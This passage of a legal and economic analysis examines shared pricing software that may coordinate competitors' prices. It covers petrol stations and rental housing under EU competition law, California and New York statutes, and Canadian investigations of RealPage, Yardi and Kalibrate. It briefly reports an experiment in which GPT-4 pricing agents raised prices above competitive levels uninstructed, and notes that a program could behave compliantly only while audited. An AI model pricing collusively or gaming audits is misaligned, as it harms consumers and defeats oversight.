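Whether drivers overpay depends much more on whether competing stations share a provider than on the provider's size. Suppose ten providers each serve a tenth of a country's petrol stations, and each sets prices for both stations in every town where it operates. None of the ten is likely to be dominant, because a station can switch to any of the other nine. Yet drivers everywhere could pay 55 instead of 40, just as they could if one dominant provider served the whole country.

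Enforcement under Article 102 is also slow and usually comes after the harm. The Commission opened its case over Google's treatment of rival shopping-comparison services in 2010, reached a decision in 2017 and had to defend it in court until 2024. A provider accused of a new kind of abuse would contest the legal theory as well as the facts. The Commission can order a firm to stop the suspected conduct while it investigates, but it has rarely done so.

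The limits of the new abuse would be hard to define. If a court held that a dominant supplier may not set competing customers' prices for their combined profit unless its service requires this, the rule could catch a ride-hailing platform that sets fares for thousands of drivers who might otherwise compete on price. The platform would say the common fare is part of its service, and a court would have little to guide it in deciding whether that was true. A legislature could consult such platforms before deciding whether to exempt them, but a court hearing a case about petrol stations could not, even though its ruling would apply to dominant firms in every industry.

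The argument about size is the strongest of these. It shows that Article 102 cannot be enough on its own, but it does not justify letting a dominant provider keep coordinating its customers' prices until a legislature acts. The argument about delay is weaker, because legislation is slow too.

### A gap in the law or a lack of evidence

*When Prices Align and No One Has Spoken* summarizes an argument Gauci makes at length in the law journal *ERA Forum*. He imagines three banks in a concentrated mortgage market. Each runs its own pricing software, which monitors the other two banks and adjusts its own bank's rate. Within months, all three rates are close together and well above the competitive level. The banks have had no contact, shared no data and used no common supplier.

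Gauci calls the gap in the law "doctrinal, not evidential". He thinks an authority that knew everything would still find no infringement, because Article 101 requires some interaction between the firms and here there was none. He therefore disagrees with the common view among lawyers that the problem is one of detection and proof.

He excludes shared providers from the argument. He thinks cases like RealPage fit the established categories because they involve shared software and pooled private data. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, also thinks Article 101 can cover hub-and-spoke arrangements, and worries about self-learning programs that separate firms run.

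Gauci's reasoning nevertheless applies to customers who know nothing about the joint pricing. An authority might obtain the provider's source code, which proves the joint pricing, and every email its customers ever sent, which together prove that they did not know about it. Under *Eturas* and *VM Remonts*, stronger evidence of their ignorance would weaken the authority's case against them. Proving that they shared a tool would not be enough if Article 101 also requires awareness.

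The argument does not carry over to Article 102 because the three banks have only responded to their rivals, whereas a provider that maximizes its customers' combined profit has chosen to coordinate their prices. Gauci objects to stretching Article 101 to cover conduct "it was never written to see", but he does not raise this objection to Article 102, which requires no contact between the firms.

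### Making the provider liable for what it does

In 2018 the German Monopolies Commission raised the possibility of making third parties, such as software providers, liable for their part in algorithmic collusion. *AC-Treuhand* already makes a provider liable for helping a cartel, so a rule against contributing to the customers' infringement would add little, and it would not apply if the customers had committed no infringement. To cover that case, a new rule would have to make the provider liable whether or not its customers were. An authority would then need to prove that the provider set competing customers' prices to raise their combined profit, but not that the provider was dominant or that anyone had agreed to it.

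Brambilla suggests several forms of liability for developers and users of collusive software. Strict product liability, which makes a supplier pay for harm its product causes even if it was not at fault, suits hidden joint pricing best. Drivers could claim compensation from the provider without proving what it intended. But a provider would also have to pay for coordination it did not want and could not have predicted.

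Joint liability would let drivers claim their whole loss from either the provider or a station. In the two-seller example, a station that knew nothing could face a claim for 1,350 per period, although its own profit rose by only 225. Vicarious liability, which makes one firm answer for another's acts, could have a similar result if stations had to answer for their provider. The Court of Justice declined to impose liability that broad in *VM Remonts*.

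### Registers, customer limits and fees

Dorner would rather make joint pricing harder. He proposes that providers register their customers, that the law limit how many rivals may share a provider, and that large providers not charge fees based on their customers' profits or sales.

With a register, an authority could see where rivals share a provider and compare prices in those towns with prices in similar towns where the stations use different software. This would help when customers know nothing they could report. Publishing the register might make it harder for a station to deny that it could have foreseen joint pricing, since it could learn that its rival used the same software. But publication would be riskier, because stations that wanted to coordinate would also learn which provider to choose.

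The effect of a customer limit depends on how strict it is. Suppose a larger town has four stations, with the same costs as before. For every 1 a station adds to its price, it again loses two units of sales, and its three rivals split one of them equally. All four charge 40 if they compete and 55 if one provider sets their prices jointly.

| Most stations one provider may serve | Price if each provider prices its customers jointly |
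|---|---|
| Four | 55 |
| Two | 43.75 |
| One | 40 |

A limit of two therefore removes three quarters of the markup, as long as the two providers' programs do not learn to accommodate each other. But someone has to decide which stations are rivals, which is difficult on a motorway, where each station competes with the next. Each provider would also have less local data to forecast from, even if it had never priced any stations jointly.

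Banning fees based on profits or sales would do less. The ban would remove the provider's direct share in higher prices, but the provider could still charge a higher flat fee if its software makes each customer 225 better off per period. Harrington and Ortner find no markup under fixed fees, but their assumptions do not fit two uninformed stations in a small town. The ban would also remove the incentive to improve forecasts that a provider has when it is paid by results.

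### Design duties and audits

A more direct rule would require the software to set each customer's prices for that customer's profit alone. It would let a provider keep all its customers and most of the benefits of its data, but an authority would have to check that the provider complied.

Gauci would require a firm to assess, before its pricing software goes live, whether the software is likely to keep prices up. The duty would apply in markets where three or fewer firms hold most of the national supply of mortgages, consumer credit or personal insurance. The firm would consider the same factors that authorities use to judge whether a merger would encourage coordination. Gauci places the duty on the banks because his example has no software provider. Where there is one, the duty would make more sense for the provider, since it knows what the program maximizes and its customers may not.

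Checking the program itself is difficult. Hartline, Long and Zhang point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that reading source code takes costly expertise, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Tests on invented data cover only a tiny share of the situations the program will encounter. A program could also comply only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did.

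One proposal is to test the data that the pricing software records in use. The software varies its prices slightly at random, which lets an auditor estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices. For each price the seller charged, the auditor works out how much more the seller could have earned by always replacing that price with another. If the gain is small, the seller was pricing in its own interest and passes. The auditor does not need to know the seller's costs, because the seller passes if there is a single cost figure at which the gain is small.

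The two-seller example shows how far this helps. If its rival charges 55, a seller with a unit cost of 10 would do best at 43.75, but one with a cost of 32.5 would do best at 55. An auditor who does not know the cost cannot yet object to a price of 55. Now suppose demand grows, so that each seller sells 140 − 2p + r. The joint price rises to 75, which is a seller's best price only if its cost is 42.5. No single cost explains both prices exactly. But a seller with a cost of 37.5 would earn only 12.5 less per period than its best profit in either case, so the auditor would need a lot of data to tell these prices from the seller's best ones.

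The test becomes much stronger if the auditor knows the sellers' costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest that when sellers report their costs to a pricing tool, a regulator could require prices that are competitive at those costs. At a reported cost of 10, the seller at 55 gives up about 253 per period and clearly fails the test. Many pricing providers already ask for cost data, so an audit may work better on them than on sellers that run their own software.

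### What a reform of EU law could change

Regulation 1/2003 governs how the Commission and national authorities enforce Articles 101 and 102, and in 2025 the Commission consulted on revising it. A revision could shorten the delay, for instance by making interim orders easier to obtain. But the Regulation deals with procedure, so faster orders or better access to a provider's data would not make joint pricing an abuse if the courts held that it was not.

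A market-investigation power would change more, because an authority that studied a market and found something harming competition could order a remedy without proving that anyone broke the law. The UK's CMA has such a power under the Enterprise Act 2002, and Germany gave its authority a similar one in 2023. Article 17 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission inquire into a sector, but as Gauci notes, the inquiry ends in a report.

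The Commission considered a power of this kind in 2020, partly out of concern about markets that algorithms had made more transparent. It then chose the Digital Markets Act instead, which regulates large "gatekeeper" platforms and would probably not cover a specialist in petrol pricing. Gauci, writing after Germany's Amazon decision of February 2026, still says an EU-wide power is needed.

Such a power would work well in the country with ten providers, because the authority could order all ten to price each station separately without deciding whether any was dominant or any customer knew. It would not help drivers who had already overpaid, because a remedy imposed without an infringement gives them no basis for damages under competition law. Nor could the authority impose fines.

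### California's ban on agreements and coercion

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law, and applies to all products and services. The California Division of Petroleum Market Oversight considered it relevant to petrol prices and wrote to the industry about it in *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* covers anyone who uses or distributes a "common pricing algorithm", except the end consumer. It defines the term as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the definition does not distinguish between public and private data, so it would cover a provider that coordinates its customers' prices using only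 those shown on forecourt signs.

Subsection (a) prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. Subsection (b) prohibits using or distributing one if the user or distributor "coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price". Subsection (b) requires no agreement between competitors and no market power.

A station that does not know about the joint pricing is still using a common pricing algorithm, because its rival uses the program too. But it has joined no conspiracy, and its only contract is a licence for software that it thinks will serve its own business. To apply subsection (a), a court would have to read the joint pricing into that licence, and the same difficulty arises under Article 101. Subsection (b) does not apply because the station coerces no one.

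The provider may also escape liability. It distributes the algorithm, but it cannot conspire alone, and it does not obviously coerce a station by setting a price that the station has authorized it to set. The section does not define coercion. A court might include deception, but that would stretch the ordinary meaning of the word. The law would much more easily reach a provider that threatens to withdraw its software from stations that reject its recommendations. California's law therefore adds more when a provider openly pressures stations than when its software sets prices automatically and no one notices.

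AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help drivers obtain the provider's records. But if those records showed that the stations knew nothing, the drivers would have proved that the pricing was joint and also that there was no conspiracy. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe the law's ban on agreements as the "same prohibited conduct" with a lower pleading standard.

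An earlier draft before the California Legislature (2025) went much further and would have banned using or distributing any pricing algorithm that used, or had learned from, competitors' private data. It required neither an agreement nor coercion, so the unaware station could have broken the law by leaving its software switched on. The draft would also have covered a provider that pooled data but priced every station separately, but not one that coordinated prices using public data. According to Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025), the bill's author narrowed it to avoid affecting typical business practices.

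### New York's ban on rent-setting software

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to residential rents. It bans landlords and property managers from using certain algorithms to set rents, and separately bans anyone from facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by licensing the software to them (HSF Kramer, *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect*, 2025).

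Both bans depend on whether the software performs a "coordinating function". *Senate Bill S7882* (New York State Senate, 2025) includes in this collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords that are not under the same parent company. Newsday adds that the law covers software that recommends rents, renewal terms or ideal occupancy levels. It makes no difference whether the software maximizes one landlord's profit or everyone's.

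The facilitation ban applies to a provider that acts "knowingly or with reckless disregard", and a provider that secretly coordinates rents acts knowingly. But the ban refers to an agreement among landlords, and landlords who are unaware of the coordination have not made one. An authority could argue that licensing the software is enough, since the law names it as a way of facilitating an agreement. The provider would reply that the law still requires an agreement among the landlords.

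The landlords' ban does not have this problem. HSF Kramer describes it without any requirement of agreement or knowledge. Even if a court required knowledge, a landlord would presumably need to know only that the software pooled several owners' data and recommended rents, facts that providers tend to advertise. The law could therefore reach an unaware landlord more easily than it could reach the provider that misled that landlord.

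| Rule | Customer that knows nothing | Provider that hides joint pricing |
|---|---|---|
| California, agreements | Not liable | Not liable unless someone knowingly joined in |
| California, coercion | Not liable | Liable only if its conduct counts as coercion |
| California, earlier draft | Liable if the software used rivals' private data | Liable if the software used rivals' private data |
| New York, use by landlords | Probably liable | Outside this ban |
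| New York, facilitation | Outside this ban | Uncertain, because the landlords have made no agreement |

RealPage sued in November 2025 to stop the law. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2025) relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and called the law a "Rent Advice Statute". New York's attorney general answered that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow (Multifamily Dive, 2026).

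On 29 September 2026, federal judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked New York's ban on landlords using pricing software. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized* explains that she treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if the law reasonably fits its goals. She thought New York would probably fail that test, but called the decision a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposed the state's request for her to reconsider, and that the order blocks only part of the law.

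The First Amendment does not bind European legislators, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression and the freedom to run a business. The New York ruling still suggests how to draft a safer rule. New York restricted advice from any software that pooled landlords' data, whether or not the advice was harmful. A ban on maximizing rivals' combined profit would fit its purpose more closely. Where the software changes prices automatically, it gives no advice that could be protected as speech.

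### What new rules could cost

Pricing software has benefits. Dorner lists lower costs for sales departments, faster price cuts when supply improves, and less searching for consumers. Some proposals threaten these benefits much more than others. A rule against joint maximization would still allow forecasting, whereas California's earlier draft would have denied providers most of the data that makes a shared forecast better than a seller's own.

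Over-breadth is harder to avoid, because a simple test tends to cover too much and a precise one is hard to enforce. New York's authorities can establish that software pools landlords' data without analysing rents, but that test would also cover a provider that priced every building separately. A test based on what the software maximizes would exclude that provider, but applying it requires the kind of audit that Hartline and colleagues propose, which no regulator has experience of running on a whole market.

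Critics can also say that legislation would be premature, since no European authority has publicly accused a provider of coordinating the prices of customers who did not know about it. Dorner accepts this objection only for self-learning programs that firms run separately. For those programs, he would rather watch for early signs of trouble, partly so that legislators can write the law for the technology firms end up using. That reason for waiting does not apply to shared providers, which can coordinate prices with the software they already have.

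A confidential register would be a sensible first step. It would cost honest providers little, and regulators could use it to compare prices, which would help them judge whether customer limits or compulsory audits were worth their greater cost.

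## Whether dominance and harm can be proved

To prove that a provider has abused its own dominant position, an authority needs facts about two markets. It has to show that the provider is dominant, most likely in the supply of pricing software, and that consumers in the market where its customers sell lost out because the provider coordinated prices, not only because its forecasts were good. Canada's competition authority investigated two suppliers of rent-setting software for abuse of dominance and could establish neither dominance nor substantial harm.

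### One provider, three market shares

An authority normally starts by defining the relevant market, meaning the products and the geographic area within which competition is close enough to limit what a firm can charge. A provider can lead the market for pricing software even if its customers account for little of the petrol market.

Suppose a country has 10,000 petrol stations. Of these, 3,000 license pricing software from specialist suppliers, 2,000 use software that an oil company wrote for its own stations, and 5,000 set their prices by hand. One provider supplies 1,800 of the stations that license software.

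| What the authority counts | Number of stations | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that license pricing software | 3,000 | 60% |
| Stations that use any pricing software | 5,000 | 36% |
| All stations | 10,000 | 18% |

Except in unusual circumstances, the European Commission treats a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance in itself. Below 40%, it considers dominance generally unlikely but possible if customers depend on the firm or its competitors cannot expand. The draft guidelines suggested that firms with very low shares might be dominant, and the law firm Freshfields welcomed the final version's retreat from that position. Under these thresholds, the same provider is probably dominant if the authority counts only licensed software in the market, and probably not if it also counts the oil company's program.

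The right count depends on what a station could do if the provider raised its fee. An independent owner cannot use the oil company's private program unless the company starts selling it. Going back to pricing by hand is realistic only if the software adds little. Both points favour the narrowest count. The US Justice Department also pleaded a market for commercial revenue management software in its case against RealPage.

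The usual test for a market's boundaries is whether a single owner of all the products in question could profitably raise their price by a small amount, usually 5% to 10%. The test can mislead in these cases because firms may already have raised the price above the competitive level. The European Commission warns against starting from such a price, a mistake known as the cellophane fallacy.

In the two-seller example, a single owner of both stations could raise the competitive price of 40 by 10%, to 44, and each station's profit would rise from 1,800 to 1,904. The two stations are therefore a market of their own. If the authority starts from the joint price of 55 instead, a 10% increase to 60.5 cuts each station's profit from 2,025 to about 1,995. The authority would then wrongly conclude that some other station or product was holding the price down.

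Petrol markets are also local. When the Canadian Competition Bureau (2026) reviewed an acquisition in Ontario's Niagara region, it found that nearby stations often compete by reacting to each other's prices, and it obtained the sale of one station and one truck-fuelling site. An 18% share of a country's stations is therefore weak evidence of the share in any one town.

If 18% of stations use the provider's software and are scattered at random, both stations use it in only about 3% of towns with two stations (18% of 18%). The provider could not raise prices through joint pricing in the other 97%. Even if every customer's only rival were also a customer, joint pricing would reach only 18% of stations. So a provider that is clearly dominant in software may harm only a small share of drivers.

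### Whether the authority must define every town's market

Defining a separate petrol market for every affected town would take an authority a long time. The Court of Justice's *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 might spare it some of that work. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, compatible with an app for charging electric cars. The European Commission reads the judgment to mean that if a firm is dominant on an upstream market, an authority may not have to define the downstream market where the conduct has exclusionary effects.

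The software market is upstream of the petrol markets, so the authority could define the software market carefully and describe the petrol markets more loosely. But the judgment concerned exclusion, while drivers complain about high prices, so a court might want a firmer definition of the petrol markets before it accepts that the price in a particular town was unfair.

The authority would in any case need to know which stations compete, because pricing two distant stations together changes nothing. The provider's program could help identify them, because to maximize two stations' combined profit, it must estimate how many sales one gains when the other raises its price. If the program uses that estimate to set both prices, it is treating the stations as competitors, and the provider could not easily deny that they compete.

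Article 102 also requires dominance in a substantial part of the internal market. The EU courts have accepted a region within a Member State, and even a single port, as substantial. A provider that dominates software supply in one region could therefore qualify, but one whose only customers are two stations in a small town probably could not.

### Signs of dominance beyond market share

A 60% share matters less if the provider could quickly lose it. The European Commission accepts that high shares can be short-lived in fast-growing markets, but even there it treats stable high shares as a reliable sign of dominance. Pricing software has spread quickly in some markets, and landlords in Canada quickly cut back their use of it.

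The provider's data can make its market share more durable. The Commission counts unique data, large accumulated datasets and the ability to process them among the barriers to entry. Their importance varies by industry. A new software company can collect petrol prices, which are visible from the road, but it cannot see how much petrol each station sells. Hotel bookings and signed rents are even harder to observe from outside, so an established provider has a larger advantage in those industries.

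Customers may also find it hard to switch, and the Commission counts lock-in, inertia and behavioural biases among the obstacles. A station that leaves the provider has to connect new software to its pumps and tills. With only two stations in town, leaving may also end the joint price and cost the station 225 per period. The station would probably blame the new software for that loss and return to the old provider.

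Some customers have the power to resist the provider. The Commission looks at whether they can switch quickly, help a new supplier enter or make the product in-house, rather than just negotiate well. An oil company with a thousand stations could write its own pricing program, which the owner of one station could not do. The oil company's strength would not necessarily help the provider's defence, because buyer power that protects only some customers may not rule out dominance.

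Pricing software may also come as an add-on to a larger system. Yardi, for example, includes its rent-setting tool in its suite of property-management products. If such a tool worked only with its maker's own system, landlords would be choosing their pricing software when they chose a system. The maker could then argue that competition between systems limits its market power.

The Commission accepts that argument only if customers can make an informed choice that accounts for lifetime costs, are likely to do so, and would choose other systems in sufficient numbers and soon enough if the maker exploited them. Hidden joint pricing undermines the first condition because landlords cannot account for something they do not know about. The authority would still have to prove dominance from the other evidence.

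### Why Canada closed its RealPage and Yardi inquiry

The Competition Bureau began investigating the Canadian businesses of RealPage and Yardi in January 2025. According to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq, tenants and advocacy groups had raised concerns, and the US government had already sued RealPage. RealPage's products included YieldStar, AI Revenue Management and Lease Rent Options. Yardi sold Revenue IQ, formerly called RENTmaximizer.

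Canada's Competition Bureau considered abuse of dominance under section 79 of the Competition Act separately from anticompetitive agreements under section 90.1. Under its *Abuse of Dominance Enforcement Guidelines*, a firm is dominant if it substantially or completely controls a market. This resembles the European concept of dominance, but Canadian law requires a substantial effect on competition.

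DLA Piper's *Competition Bureau closes investigation into RealPage and Yardi* (2025) reports that the Bureau looked for dominance both in revenue management software and in rental housing. It examined three kinds of conduct:

- The companies collected landlords' confidential data and combined it to recommend rents.
- Their algorithms contained rules that could artificially raise the recommendations.
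- Their software rewarded landlords for following its recommendations or made them harder to reject.

The Bureau's three concerns were all about things a provider can do by itself. It therefore treated a provider's design choices as a possible abuse, even though the provider rented out no apartments. Brunton's theory about RealPage concentrates on data, but two of the Bureau's concerns were about how the companies influenced rents.

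On 10 November 2025 the Competition Bureau (2025) closed the inquiry because landlords had not used the software widely enough to harm competition substantially. The Bureau also could not "conclude that either firm occupied a dominant position", as quoted by DLA Piper. Use of the software had grown gradually after its introduction, but landlords across the country had cut back significantly since late 2024, following public concern.

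Low adoption is a good reason to doubt that tenants suffered much harm, but a weaker reason to doubt dominance in software. A firm can hold most of a small market, as does the provider with 60% of licensed software and 18% of stations. A European authority could therefore find such a provider dominant and still struggle to show that its conduct affected many consumers.

The Bureau did not clear the software. It remained concerned about the effect on rents, and Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, notes that the Bureau may reopen the inquiry if it obtains further information. The Bureau also advised landlords and providers to check whether their software uses competitors' confidential data, sets price floors or penalizes anyone who rejects a recommendation.

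One piece of the Bureau's advice could make unilateral coordination harder to detect. Mondaq reports that the Bureau does not want providers to tell a client whether its competitors use the same software. That makes it harder for landlords to collude knowingly, but it also keeps an honest landlord from learning that its provider could coordinate its rents with those of its competitors.

### Canada's investigation of a petrol-pricing company

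The Bureau's second investigation is closer to the two-station example. Kalibrate Canada, a subsidiary of a British company, sells data, pricing and consultancy services to petrol stations. It also holds a large historical database on Canadian fuel retailing, part of which it acquired by buying Kent Group.

On 24 July 2024 the Competition Bureau (2024) announced that the Federal Court of Canada had ordered Kalibrate to produce records and written information. The Bureau called the investigation ongoing, so it may have begun before July 2024, the starting date that Mondaq gives. The Bureau is examining how Kalibrate guides stations' prices and shows them what their competitors are doing, and whether this harms competition between stations.

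According to Mondaq, the theory of abuse is that Kalibrate may have given stations an incentive to compete less on price by using competitors' confidential data in its algorithm. The Competition Bureau is also examining whether Kalibrate made agreements that harm competition. As of May 2026, the Bureau's public list of cases showed the investigation as ongoing, with no conclusion of wrongdoing.

Article 102 leaves open whether a supplier can abuse its dominance by weakening competition among its own customers, and the abuse theory raises the same question. But nothing the Bureau has announced suggests that Kalibrate secretly maximizes stations' combined profit, and stations that buy information about their competitors know they are receiving it. A finding against Kalibrate would help show that abuse rules can apply to pricing services, but it might not settle whether they apply when a provider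 maximizes its customers' combined profit without their knowledge.

The Bureau is using the same abuse provisions to investigate Amazon, which can penalize sellers on its Canadian site if they charge significantly more than recent prices there or elsewhere. Germany's competition authority has already prohibited similar controls.

### When a provider earns most without raising the average price

Even a dominant provider can say that its customers' prices changed because its forecasts were better. Harrington and Ortner model such a case, in which a provider that sells to many well-informed sellers for a fixed fee adds no markup.

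A small change to the petrol example produces the same result. Suppose there are many stations, and each sells a − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is now its rivals' average price. The number a is 120 when demand is strong and 80 when it is weak, and each happens half the time. A unit still costs 10. Without the software, a station cannot tell whether demand is strong or weak, so it always charges the same price.

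Let the software charge m on average, adding k when demand is strong and subtracting k when it is weak. If every station uses it, each earns an average profit of:

(m − 10)(100 − m) + 20k − k²

A station that refuses the software while all the others use it can earn 2(20 + m/4)². The provider can charge a station at most the difference between this amount and what the station would earn with the software before paying the fee.

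The difference is largest when k is 10 and m is 40. The swing k raises users' profits but doesn't help a station that refuses the software, because the highs and lows cancel out for a station that cannot predict them. A higher average price helps both, but once m passes 40, each further increase helps the refusing station more. The provider can then charge less for its software, which is why it adds no markup.

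The table compares its choice with three alternatives. Drivers' surplus is the difference between what they were willing to pay for petrol and what they paid.

| How stations set prices | Price, weak demand | Price, strong demand | Average profit per station, before fees | Average drivers' surplus per station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without forecasts | 40 | 40 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Each for itself, with forecasts | 33.3 | 46.7 | about 1,889 | about 1,889 |
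| The provider maximizes its fee | 30 | 50 | 1,900 | 1,850 |
| The provider maximizes joint profit | 45 | 65 | 2,125 | about 1,063 |

The first three rows all have an average price of 40. Drivers still lose when prices follow demand, because they buy most of their petrol when it is expensive. The provider that maximizes its fee also makes prices swing more than stations with the same forecasts would, because it takes into account the sales that rivals gain when one station raises its price in a busy period. The station itself ignores that benefit. The wider swing is therefore a mild form of coordination, even though the average price stays the same.

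Joint pricing does far more damage, costing drivers about 938 per station compared with having no software. Forecasting alone would cost them about 111, and coordination accounts for the other 826 or so. An authority should therefore compare joint prices with what stations would charge with the same forecasts. If it used prices from before the software arrived, it would blame coordination for some of the effects of forecasting.

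The authority should also compare posted prices rather than revenue per unit sold. If the provider only maximizes its fee, revenue per unit rises from 40 to about 41.7, because stations sell more units at the higher price. That would look like a markup of about 4%, although the average posted price had not changed.

### Good forecasts can make room for a markup

Harrington describes a second model, in which the provider does try to maximize its subscribers' joint profit. It must still persuade each of them to adopt the software and charge the prices it recommends. It can add a higher markup when demand varies more, because a seller that refuses loses a more valuable forecast.

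The petrol example shows how strong this effect can be. If the software is free and demand swings by 10 around its average of 100, stations will accept an average price of up to about 44.7 before they do better without the software. If demand swings by 20, they will accept up to about 49.4. If it swings by 32, the provider can set the full joint price, which averages 55, and every station is still better off using the software.

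Harrington warns authorities not to close a case just because the software works well. Excellent forecasts give a provider a legitimate reason to exist, but they also give it more room to raise prices. A provider that adds nothing to its customers' forecasts is suspicious, because it is hard to see what they would be paying for other than coordination.

### A test based on how many rivals subscribe

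Harrington proposes a test for unlawful agreements based on the two models. If sellers have agreed to coordinate through a provider, subscribers' prices should rise as more of their competitors subscribe. If there is no agreement, subscribers' average price should stay the same.

The earlier example of a town with four stations shows the pattern. Stations without the software set whatever price is best for them.

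| Stations using the provider | Subscribers' price under joint pricing | Other stations' price | Subscribers' price if each is priced separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Two | 43.1 | 40.6 | 40 |
| Three | 47.7 | 41.9 | 40 |
| Four | 55 | none left | 40 |

The test cannot prove an agreement if the provider might be acting alone, because prices would rise in the same way as under secret joint pricing. This weakness matters less under Article 102 than under Article 101.

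Prices may rise for other reasons, however. Stations may buy software where they already expect their margins to grow. Separate programs may also learn to avoid price wars, and prices could rise further as more stations use them. In that case, the provider would not have set the stations' prices jointly.

Harrington also suggests auditing the algorithm. An auditor would vary the number of subscribers and see whether the price rises with it in most states of demand. In the United States, a private plaintiff could do this only after a court orders the provider to disclose its program. The European Commission can demand information during an investigation, so it could run the audit before deciding whether to bring a case. It could also check whether the program includes one station's profit when it sets another's price. If the program does, that would rule out separate learning as the explanation.

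### What happened to petrol margins and rents

The best-known evidence on petrol comes from a study of Germany that Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. They had no list of stations that had bought pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices, and then examined what happened to margins.

Marty and Warin (2025) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that margins rose by around 5% and that local prices settled at higher levels as more stations adopted the same tool. Assad and colleagues found that margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them adopted.

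This is strong evidence that the software weakened competition, because better forecasts should also have helped stations with no competitor and stations that were the first in their town to buy the software. The pattern does not show how the software weakened competition, since both joint pricing and separate programs that learned from each other could have produced it. Harrington, citing the study, is confident that the algorithm caused the higher prices, but that does not prove its provider intended them.

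A 5% higher margin means a price increase of less than 5%. In the two-seller example, it would raise the competitive margin from 30 to 31.5 and the price from 40 to 41.5, or 3.75%, whereas full joint pricing raises the margin by 50%. The average German increase is therefore far below what a provider pricing every station jointly would achieve in the example, although increases could be larger in some towns.

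*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a July 2024 working paper by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, is the main study of rental housing and examines whether pricing software brings efficiency or coordination. It combines data on American apartment buildings with information about which managers had adopted the software. Adopters changed their rents more in response to the market, charging more in booms and less in downturns, which is consistent with better forecasting.

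To look for coordination, the study compared actual rents with those an economic model predicted if managers set prices separately or jointly. Harrington cites the study as evidence of rents above the competitive level, so the two effects can occur together. But the evidence of coordination depends on how well the model captures tenants' choices and landlords' costs, and a provider's experts would contest both.

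High prices alone do not prove that a provider coordinated them. Experiments can rule out some explanations for high prices, because researchers know exactly what objective each program was given. In simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, separate programs learned to charge high prices and to punish price cuts, though each was set only to maximise its own profit. Marty and Warin also describe research in which programs settled on high prices because they stopped trying new ones.

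Language models can also raise prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. This happened in a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in which simulated competitors set prices using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose.

A provider that writes one set of instructions for many customers could therefore raise prices without programming a joint target. An authority would find it harder to call that an abuse, because each copy of the model would be setting prices to increase its own customer's profit. The authority's case would be stronger if the provider had tested several wordings and chosen the one that produced the highest prices across the market.

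### The provider's efficiency defence

A dominant firm can defend itself by showing that its conduct was objectively necessary or produced efficiencies that outweigh the harm. The European Commission considers the justification principles in its 2026 guidelines relevant to exploitative as well as exclusionary conduct. The provider must support its defence with convincing arguments and evidence. Vague claims, or ones based only on its own commercial interests, are not enough.

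Improving a product can be a legitimate aim, but the conduct must be proportionate to it. A provider would find it difficult to argue that its conduct was necessary, because it can improve its forecasts without adding one station's profit to another's.

The provider must meet all four conditions of the efficiency defence. It must first show that real, verifiable efficiencies follow directly from the conduct in question. Whether it can do so depends on which conduct the authority objects to, because combining many stations' data may well improve forecasts, but maximizing the stations' joint profit does not. The provider could argue that higher fees pay for better software, but the Commission gives a similar example, higher profits funding more research, of a link that is normally too indirect.

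The second condition is that the benefits at least compensate the consumers who were harmed. In the two-seller example, no cost saving could lower prices enough to do this. If a unit costs c to supply, two jointly priced stations charge 50 + c/2. Even if petrol cost the stations nothing, drivers would pay 50, above the competitive price of 40.

The provider also cannot rely on its customers' higher profits. The Commission may count benefits on a related market only if they go to substantially the same group that suffered the harm. The profits go to stations, not to the drivers who pay the higher prices. Lower prices in one town would not normally make up for higher prices in another either.

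Forecasting is easier to defend where supply is limited. Marty and Warin note that prices that follow demand can prevent shortages and encourage people to buy at quieter times. A hotel can fill empty rooms by charging less in a quiet week, which benefits some guests. The Commission considers the effect on consumers as a group, so those gains could be weighed against higher prices in a busy week. Blakes (2026) reports that respondents to the Competition Bureau's consultation on algorithmic pricing also pointed to such efficiencies, while warning about collusion.

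Third, the provider must show that it could not achieve similar efficiencies in a less harmful way. The obvious alternative is to keep the data and the forecasts but price each station separately. A provider that prices jointly would have to explain why separate pricing would be significantly less efficient, and its own tests may show that it would not be.

Finally, the conduct must not remove all or most of the remaining competition. In a town where both stations use the software, joint pricing removes all price competition between them. A provider with only a few customers in a large city could meet this condition more easily, but its joint pricing would have less effect there.

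The Commission applies the four conditions on a sliding scale, so the more harmful the conduct, the less likely the defence is to succeed. A provider that maximizes its customers' joint profit has almost no defence, while one accused only of pooling data has a serious defence if it can measure the improvement in its forecasts and show that consumers benefit.

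## Who would be liable

If a court accepts that joint pricing is an abuse, a dominant provider that does it deliberately would probably be liable alone. Its customers' liability depends mainly on what they knew. The table sets out the combinations, assuming the firms are dominant wherever Article 102 requires it.

| Who knew about the joint pricing | Article 101 | Article 102, provider dominant | Article 102, firms collectively dominant |
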